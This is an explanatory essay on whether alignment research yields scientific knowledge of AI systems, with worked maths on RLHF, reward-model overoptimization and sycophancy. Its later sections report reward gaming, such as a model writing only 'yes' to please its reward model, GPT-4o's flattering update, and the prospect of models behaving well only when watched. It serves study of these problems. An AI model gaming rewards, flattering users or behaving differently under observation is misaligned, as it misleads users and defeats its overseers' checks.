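# Does alignment research advance the scientific understanding of AI systems?

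## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on finding out when they do not. The usual argument for it is that AI systems are growing more capable, and a capable system that pursues the wrong thing could do great harm. Some people also argue that the research is worth doing now because trying to align AI systems produces general knowledge of how they learn, compute and generalize (apply what they learned to situations not met in training). This second argument may appeal even to readers who think such harm is unlikely.

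To judge the argument, a reader has to know what is missing from the current understanding of AI systems. This isn't obvious, because the companies that build these systems can inspect every part of them.

### What developers know about a neural network, and what they don't

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that consists of many simple units, called neurons after a loose resemblance to brain cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum:

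output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant added to the sum, and f is the fixed rule, for instance "turn any negative number into zero". The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. In a language model, the numbers fed into the first layer represent text, and the last layer's outputs give a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

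The weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them rather than a person setting them by hand. The algorithm compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples or rewards. One form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce answers that people prefer.

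During this process, the network comes to represent patterns that no programmer put there. In an example from the same report, the early layers of an image-processing network may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into something like a face.

A developer can look up any parameter and still not know why the model behaves as it does. A single parameter means almost nothing alone, and a model has billions of them. Anyone who has the parameters can redo the calculation for a given input, but that doesn't provide a shorter description of what the network is doing, such as a general rule it follows, or a way to predict its answer to a new input without running it. The 2026 report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that how models gain capabilities and why they act as they do are "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

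Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about alignment, goes further in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Soares writes that early AI researchers were at least trying to develop a theory of cognition, whereas most people in the field today build huge networks without trying to understand them. One person who replied to the post finds it odd to think that AI became less scientific just when researchers got working machine intelligence to study. That is a fair point, though having a working system to study is only the start of a science. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI to steam engines, which engineers built before anyone had the scientific understanding needed to prevent disasters.

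### Three forms of the claim

The claim that alignment research produces science is easily confused with the claim that alignment needs science. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) defends the second claim. It argues that alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which shapes the structures inside the model, which in turn determine behaviour, so alignment requires a deep scientific understanding of the whole chain. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow that alignment research produces this understanding, just as bridge builders need metallurgy but don't necessarily discover it themselves.

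The claim that alignment research produces the science of AI systems can be weak or strong. The weak form is that alignment research has produced some general knowledge of neural networks. One solid finding would make this true, so it is hard to deny but not very informative. The strong form is that alignment research is a main source of such knowledge. Judging this requires comparing alignment research with other sources, including university work on the theory of deep learning and everything companies learn while trying to build better products.

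Neither form of the claim is enough to establish the practical conclusion that people should do alignment research now. The knowledge would also have to arrive in time to be useful, and its value would have to outweigh the harm from acceleration, where alignment research brings more capable AI sooner. The practical conclusion can be true even if the strong form is false, because a minor source of knowledge is still worth pursuing if nobody else will supply that knowledge.

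The research agenda *Science of Deep Learning* comes close to asserting the practical conclusion. Its author argues that current understanding is so poor that simply increasing it seems like a good start. The author expects most of the projects to favour alignment, but concedes that some results could help capabilities (what an AI system is able to do, whatever goals it pursues) more than alignment, and would keep those private. A critic of the agenda disputes this expectation. The critic argues that the problem is not neglected, because everyone would like to understand how machine learning works, including the people who want more capable systems. The critic also finds it hard to see how an insight into why training works could fail to help those people.

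### Where alignment research begins and ends

Checking the claim requires a way to tell which research counts as alignment research, and researchers have argued about that for years. RLHF is the standard hard case because it makes models both more obedient and better products. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged a recurring debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and answered that it was, partly because later safety techniques built on it. Anthropic divided its own work into capabilities research, "alignment capabilities" (new methods for training models to behave well, including RLHF) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work and whether models really are aligned). Under that division, the claim about scientific knowledge is mostly about alignment science, although people who develop training methods can also learn things they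 weren't looking for.

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful for describing AI systems but much less useful for describing research. He thinks much of the confusion comes from applying them to research. He has three objections to calling work alignment research to the extent that it helps make AIs more aligned, and capabilities research to the extent that it helps make them more capable.

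One is that nobody can sort the effects of research in advance, especially when the research is good. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to objects on Earth. Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be useful in many directions at once, and gives examples from alignment research. Methods for catching a model's mistakes can also clean up training data. In one study, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Methods for getting a model to reveal knowledge it doesn't state might uncover what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, has learned about protein folding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to have a team working on the mathematical theory of agents, and was secretive about that research because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

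Ngo also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does, will regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended the development of RLHF. Most machine learning research belongs in neither category, because it only improves performance on some narrow task. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* adds a complication missing from Ngo's list. It argues that the effect of a technical advance depends on who uses it and what they do with it, so the effect can't be determined by studying the advance alone.

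In place of effects, Ngo proposes two criteria. The first is a focus on the worst case. Ordinary machine learning tries to raise average performance, whereas alignment researchers mostly want to prevent rare and serious misbehaviour, including misbehaviour that appears only when a model expects to get away with it. The second is a scientific approach, which aims to understand how networks work rather than just to make them work. Here Ngo borrows a distinction from psychology. Behaviourists studied only what animals and people did; cognitivists studied the mental processes behind it. Ngo regards most machine learning researchers as behaviourists about AI and wants more cognitivists. Crossing the two criteria gives a grid, with Ngo's own examples in the cells:

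| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (building larger models) | RLHF | Resistance to hostile inputs |
| Behaviourist science | Science of optimization | Supervising models on work that people struggle to check | AI control (getting safe work out of models that may be hostile) |
| Cognitivist science | Interpretability based on concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

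Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the steps of the network's computation. Ngo places research on a spectrum from capabilities research, near the top left corner of a diagram, to alignment research, near the bottom right.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorted about 70 research agendas by the criteria in Ngo's grid. It put "iterative alignment", the routine work of nudging a model's outputs towards what its developer wants, under engineering and the average case. Ngo assigns that corner of the grid to capabilities research, although the work is commonly called alignment. Arb roughly estimates that more than 500 people work full-time in that corner.

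A commenter on Ngo's post proposed a simpler rule, which classifies research as alignment or capabilities according to whether its main goal is to make AIs aligned or to make them more capable. Ngo objected that many interpretability researchers just want to understand networks, and that someone might train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) sincerely intending to study its alignment. Ngo also worried that a field that sorts work by motive will reward people for professing the right beliefs. The commenter was willing to call research driven by pure curiosity "basic science", and thought motives were easier to judge than long-run effects because people usually state their motives.

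In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similar rule for the wider field. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They add that such boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as an expert.

Defining alignment research by its goal leaves two questions open to evidence: whether it yields scientific understanding, and whether it speeds up capabilities. Ngo's definition makes a scientific approach part of what alignment research is, so the claim that it yields scientific understanding becomes partly true by definition. A definition by effects that excluded any work that sped up capabilities would rule out, by definition, any finding that alignment research does so. Defining by goal does leave some uncertainty about work with mixed motives,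 which are common in RLHF and interpretability.

The definitions are still disputed. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the skills an AI needs for safety research from those it needs for AI research in general. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo now considers "alignment research" itself too vague or confused a concept to think clearly with. One commenter replied that empirical work can proceed before everyone agrees on what "alignment" means. That seems right, provided people keep to one meaning while they argue.

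### Five tests for a finding

Publication alone doesn't establish that a result is true, and even a true result may not generalize. Five questions help to judge how much a finding contributes.

1. Prediction: does the finding predict results that nobody had yet seen? With billions of parameters to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find some story that fits a behaviour after the fact. *Science of Deep Learning* sets a sensible standard here, which is to state a precise hypothesis, test it, and refine it until one is highly confident that it is true or that it is false.
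2. Intervention: when researchers change the thing that supposedly causes a behaviour, does the behaviour change as expected? This separates causes from mere companions.
3. Transfer: does the finding hold in other models, especially larger ones and ones that other developers trained in other ways? A fact about one network is closer to natural history than to a law.
4. Survival: does the finding stand up when other people re-examine it with better controls?
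5. Independence from motive: would people with no interest in alignment have found it anyway, and how much later?

A finding can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and amount of training. A commenter on Ngo's 2024 post used them to illustrate how research can be precise without explaining the underlying mechanism.

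There is a little evidence on whether findings survive across the field as a whole. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. A paper that announces a new result can also hardly cite a replication of it, because nobody has had time to do one. The count therefore shows that outside checks rarely come before publication, but learning how often they follow requires tracing particular findings forward.

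Navaie also wants a much higher standard than these five questions require. In Navaie's view, a safety claim has to show that a system cannot be made to do something dangerous, and the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. That standard is fair for a claim that a model is safe, but it would be the wrong one here, because a finding about how networks generalize can be true, general and useful without guaranteeing anything about the worst case.

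Independence from motive is the hardest of the five tests to judge, because it depends on what would have happened without that motive. The best available evidence is indirect: whether other groups reached the same result at about the same time, whether they already had the data and overlooked it, and whether they had a commercial reason to look. This test doesn't affect the weak form of the claim, since a finding adds to knowledge even if someone else would soon have made it, but it matters a great deal to the strong form. As for the practical conclusion, suppose a finding passes every other test, but any large AI company would have made it within a year. The alignment motive then brought the finding forward by at most a year, and the value of that time depends on how fast AI is advancing and who uses the finding first.

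## Why might trying to align a model teach us how it works?

People commonly give three reasons why alignment research might produce knowledge that other work on AI would miss. First, alignment researchers need to predict what a model will do in situations unlike its training, which they can't do from average test scores. Second, they need to distinguish models that behave alike for different internal reasons. Third, companies can build and sell a model without being able to explain it, so they leave that work to others.

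### Behaviour outside the training data

Suppose a company trains two networks to decide which complaints deserve a refund, and in the training examples the deserving complaints all happen to be long and the others short. One network might learn what makes a complaint deserving, while the other learns to measure length. Both would get perfect scores on the training examples, but the second would wrongly reject a short, justified complaint.

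*You Are What You Eat* calls this problem underspecification. The training data rule out most settings of the weights, but many settings remain that fit the data equally well, and they can give different answers on new inputs. The paper also argues that training may favour the wrong one. Here it relies on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how systems such as neural networks generalize. The theory describes an idealised learner that starts with some probability for every setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as examples come in. For each region of similar settings, one can calculate approximately

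F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average error of the best setting in the region, and λ measures the complexity of the solution. Simple solutions have a low λ, because many nearby settings do almost as well. The learner favours the region with the lowest F.

The learner can select a simpler but less accurate solution when it has little data, but with enough data it always selects the more accurate one, because n grows faster than log n. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut's average error is 0.01 higher than the intended solution's, but its λ is 10 lower. The learner then selects the shortcut until it has seen about 9,100 examples. So a developer could write training data that specify the right behaviour perfectly and still get the shortcut.

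Real networks instead learn by adjusting their weights in small steps, so the theory's predictions need checking against actual training runs. *You Are What You Eat* cites one such check, by Carroll and colleagues, on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). Early in training, the networks approached a simple solution that worked on new problems. Later they moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. The theory predicts this move from simple to complex. But the simple solution was the better one here, so the experiment supports the mechanism without showing that it makes models misaligned.

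Researchers outside alignment would also study how models generalize from their training data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) recounts that learning theorists were asking when a system generalizes long before deep learning became dominant. Hoogland also points out that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques with different data. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems produces a better reasoner, and rewarding answers that people prefer is RLHF. Whatever researchers learn about how data shape a model should therefore apply to both, so product teams have a reason to look for it too.

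Simon and colleagues say the theory they see emerging mostly makes accurate predictions about the average case, without rigorous guarantees about the worst case. Alignment researchers want a different kind of answer. Ngo thinks alignment research should focus on the worst case, which a theory could miss even if it predicts average error very well.

### Models that behave alike

Knowing what a model does may not be enough if the model could be deceptive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, compares testing for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be useful, but nobody should rely on them. Amodei describes models as grown more than built. He hopes interpretability will eventually provide something like a brain scan, which could detect a tendency to lie or seek power before it shows in behaviour.

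Anthropic has tried a small version of this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is decent evidence that looking inside a model can help, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, since Amodei doesn't say that the tools determined which teams succeeded.

How much this matters depends on how closely a model's behaviour reflects its internal structure. Commenters on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* disagreed about this. One argued that if behaviour is strong evidence about internal structure, most of the case for worrying about AI fails, because models trained with RLHF behave fairly well. Another replied that nobody knows whether behaviour is strong evidence, and that the only ways to find out are to understand the model deeply or to put it in power.

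Either answer would be a substantial discovery about neural networks, and finding it requires looking inside them, so the claim about science doesn't depend much on who is right. This also seems to be the reason most clearly tied to alignment. Someone who suspects that a model's method is "behave well while being watched" has to care which method it uses, while a company selling translations has little reason to care if two methods work equally well.

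### What companies leave unexplained

The commercial argument starts from the fact that developers have got very far without explaining how their models work. Soares thinks the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to shed little light on how they work. Simon and colleagues are much more hopeful about theory, but they agree that it plays little part in everyday practice and that developers found most of their training methods by trial and error. Companies also have an economic reason to underinvest in research that explains neural networks, because a company that discovers something general about them pays the whole cost, and its competitors can often use the result.

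Still, companies want understanding when it saves them money, even if they aren't worried about alignment. Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Trying many values on a large model would be too expensive. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how the settings should change as a network gets wider. With their method, the best learning rate stays nearly the same across widths, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory doesn't fully explain why this works as well as it does.

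Amodei complains in his essay that interpretability gets less attention than new models do, and he urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on it. But he also says that Anthropic will try to make money from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision. (Mortgage lenders, for example, may have a legal duty to explain theirs.) If interpretability is profitable, companies should eventually pay for it without encouragement from alignment researchers. Amodei would presumably answer that "eventually" is too late, because models are improving faster than the tools for understanding them. So the commercial argument is mainly about how soon companies will pay for interpretability, and about knowledge that nobody can sell.

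### The steam engine

Both optimists and pessimists like to compare AI with the steam engine. In a 2017 prize talk, the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi likened his field to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions nearly always come before the theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He thought Rahimi's complaint was like criticising James Watt for not being the theorist Carnot.

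Hoogland draws a warning from the same history. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and asked for longer-term research. Thermodynamics followed within decades, and *You Are What You Eat* concludes that engineers needed this deeper theory to make steam engines safe.

However, Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics by studying the efficiency of steam engines, not their safety. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he complained that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood", but he wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get out of heat. He dismissed the danger of steam on ships as "greatly exaggerated" in a footnote. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, likewise describes Carnot's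 goal as a general theory of efficiency. The equivalent question in AI is about capabilities.

Thermodynamics didn't quickly stop the explosions, either. Nancy Leveson writes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that engineers soon learned a lot about heat and steam in the cylinder, but boiler explosions remained a mystery. Attempts to add safety devices failed because engineers didn't understand what happened inside the boiler. In Leveson's account, that understanding brought accident rates down rapidly only well after 1850.

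Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) give tinkering more credit in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. They estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on America's western rivers and how often the boilers blew up. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.080 | 4 |
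| 1840 | 768 | 0.009 | 7 |
| 1850 | 1,624 | 0.010 | 16 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.002 | 6 |

Between 1825 and 1850, the explosion rate fell by almost 90%, but the number of explosions quadrupled because traffic grew so much. Both accounts can therefore be partly right. Langlois and colleagues attribute the falling rate to many small improvements, such as a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. They also find that an 1852 law requiring yearly pressure tests probably cut explosions further, though they can't rule out other causes.

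The same history has a much better example of safety work producing science. After an explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers experimented for five years and blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler turned into hydrogen and then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to what many people had believed. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and confusion about the causes lasted for years.

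People trying to prevent explosions learned things about how boilers worked that people studying efficiency had overlooked, but the general theory came from studying efficiency. If AI follows the same pattern, alignment research should be good at explaining failures but not especially likely to produce the deepest theory. AI may not follow the pattern, because a model might behave differently when it is being tested, which a boiler can't do. Steamboat builders could also learn from repeated explosions, and pessimists about AI doubt that developers will get that many chances.

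### Objections

Many people want to understand neural networks for reasons unrelated to alignment. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, asked for simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn the subject without it looking like magic. Simon and colleagues, who wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, mostly work at universities and list curiosity among their motives. Such work is a good objection to the idea that understanding depends on alignment research. But Simon and colleagues also report that interpretability, a field they associate closely with Anthropic and the AI safety community, has given theorists new phenomena to explain. They compare interpretability to biology and their own subject to physics. This suggests that without alignment researchers, the science would lose a source of new phenomena, even if the theorists carried on.

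A more damaging objection is that much alignment work only patches problems. Soares complains that AI companies use "alignment" to mean getting a model to stop saying bad words. *You Are What You Eat* cites studies in which researchers easily undid safety fine-tuning, which suggests the training had made only shallow changes.

One of Soares's critics, replying to the same post, describes a failure that shows how a patch differs from an explanation. The critic was training a language model with rewards from a second model, which answered yes or no to a question about each text. The second model was more likely to answer yes if the text contained the word "yes". The first model became a little more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and finally wrote nothing else. A standard safeguard, a penalty for straying too far from the original model's predictions, didn't help because the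 original model also predicted another "yes" after several in a row.

The usual remedy is to stop training before things get that bad, but someone who did only that would have a usable model without knowing what had gone wrong. By working out why the safeguard failed, the critic learned that repetition raises the probability of more repetition in language models generally. Alignment work produces many failures like this one, but they teach us how models work only if someone explains them. The number of people who routinely adjust model outputs is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone is learning.

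Other researchers accept that alignment work produces knowledge but doubt that this is the knowledge people will need. Soares imagines testing a future dictator by putting him in pretend charge of a town. His good behaviour there wouldn't tell you much, because he knows the townspeople can still stop him. A theory of AI minds could pass every laboratory test and then fail the first time a model could actually take power, as Newton's mechanics works for satellites but fails near the speed of light. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky still regard AI development as closer to alchemy than to science.

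The critic with the yes-writing model found this too gloomy and argued that neural networks are fairly robust, because later parts of a network can correct for damage to earlier ones. A defender of Soares compared machine learning to ancient medicine, saying that researchers have a few useful rules but little ability to explain or predict what a particular system does.

Soares may be right that the hard part lies elsewhere, but this wouldn't make the findings false or useless as science. He says that interpretability researchers are laying an important foundation stone for a future science of artificial minds. To have such a science, though, researchers would have to write, by hand, small programs that do things only trained networks could do before, and predict a network's strange failures before anyone had seen them.

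## What did training on human feedback reveal about language models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an attempt to solve an alignment problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. This works well when someone can write down how to calculate the reward, as in a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. If a programmer rewards the robot using a simple formula for cleanliness, it will often score well without doing what the programmer wanted.

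They solved this by learning the reward from people's choices. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. One network learned to predict these choices, and another learned to act in ways that the first scored highly. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward. Earlier researchers had also trained systems on human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks, so this alignment work mostly scaled up an existing idea.

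Five years later, OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). By the following year, RLHF was the main way of preparing language models for release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

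### How the method works

InstructGPT's training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.) The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. The numbers have to predict the contractors' choices through the formula

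P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer A. The training error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. If the contractor picks A, the error is 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the contractor picks B, the error is 1.31, and training moves the scores almost three times as far in the opposite direction. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction or the error, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

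In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

r − c · log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives its answer, p_old is the probability it gave before this step, and c sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If r is 1.5, c is 0.1 and training has made the answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.27. InstructGPT's final version also continued to be trained on next-word prediction on ordinary text, so that it would lose fewer of its old skills.

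If the optimization works perfectly, mathematicians can write down the model that comes out. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this standard result:

p_new is proportional to p_old · e^(r/c)

So ideal RLHF only reweights answers that the original model could already give. But an answer that users would almost never have seen can become common. With c at 0.1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 22,000.

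### What InstructGPT showed about GPT-3

The best-known result is that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also received a carefully written prompt with examples of how to follow instructions.

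The experiment behind the first result measured which answers contractors preferred on the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. It didn't measure whether the small model had caught up with the large one, although *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction, described the result as "equal performance" with about 100 times fewer parameters. GPT-3 often didn't treat a request as something to carry out. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced more ideas for stories, while the InstructGPT model of the same size wrote the story. RLHF made models worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Extra training on ordinary text repaired much of the damage, but not all of it.

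More likely, GPT-3 already had many of these abilities but didn't use them by default. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting. On one code question, it gave a proper answer about half the time. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which seems too little to teach a model most of what it knows. None of this is conclusive, since the researchers picked the example prompts by hand.

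Newer evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested these copies on school-level maths problems. With one attempt per problem, the base model (before any fine-tuning) got 56% right and the finished reasoning model got 93%. With 16 attempts, every model solved 94–97% of the problems at least once. Later training had therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. These problems are easy by current standards, and the result may not extend to problems that the base model never solves.

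Theorists have also begun to treat the base model as central. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) identifies methods for which the amount of training needed depends on how readily the base model already produces the best answers. It also finds that optimization can stall and need exponentially many steps even when the base model produces those answers readily, so an ability can be present and still take a lot of training to bring out.

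Researchers would probably have noticed these hidden abilities without an alignment motive. At about the same time, others found that fine-tuning models without human feedback, on large collections of standard language tasks phrased as instructions, improved performance on tasks outside the training set. Contractors did prefer InstructGPT to models trained on two of these collections, in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the collections, which favoured tasks that are easy to grade, whereas customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

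### Pushing too hard on the reward

The model in the previous section that ended up writing only "yes" was an extreme case of a general problem. A reward model only approximates what people want, so an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. These errors matter more as a language model is optimized harder for the reward model's score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized with both reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps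 the one the smaller model scores highest.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log term in the penalty above. The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains diminish. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a gain of only 0.75, and picking the best of about 24 million gives no gain.

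In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small reward model chose "A sponge". Out of 100, it chose a description of a tornado. The small model scored the tornado much higher than the sponge, and the gold model scored it much lower. Results for single questions are noisier than averages, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the small model chose a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

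Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well. They can partly explain why quality falls. If the small reward model's scores were the gold scores plus random noise, harder optimization would waste some effort on the noise, but quality would never fall. Quality did fall, so random noise can't be the whole explanation. They think the main cause is that optimization finds answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Like the network that judged complaints by their length, a reward model might keep giving higher scores to long answers after length has stopped helping. The drift penalty didn't solve this in their experiments. It had about the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

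Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of human comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to fit cleanly. In a simplified model, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

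√min(log M, K)

where K is the allowed KL divergence. This explains why quality at first rises in proportion to d. It also gives developers a rule, which is to let K grow in line with log M. More drift than that risks exploiting the reward model's errors, and less leaves improvements unused. The rule makes extra data look like a slow way to improve. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

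Their experiments clearly rule out much faster growth, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly. For the smallest reward model, the two formulas explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, though the larger reward models favour √log M more clearly. All three studies used an AI model to judge true quality. None measured the whole curve with human judges, a step Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

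### Flattery

A reward model also learns the personal tastes of its human raters. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for a cause in Anthropic's data on which answers people found more helpful. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and tested which features predicted the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. That year, Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how much sycophancy RLHF caused, because models also show it before RLHF.

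In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, as one would expect if people like flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

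Shapira and colleagues worked out from the reweighting formula that optimization should make flattery worse when agreeing answers are over-represented among the model's high-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, and c is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model then agrees about 40% of the time. A more accurate model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree just under 3% of the time afterward, a much smaller increase.

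They tested this on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the scores predicted whether selection would increase or decrease agreement.

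The evidence that flattery comes from human raters has become weaker, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They re-examined Anthropic's data and two other collections of human choices. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

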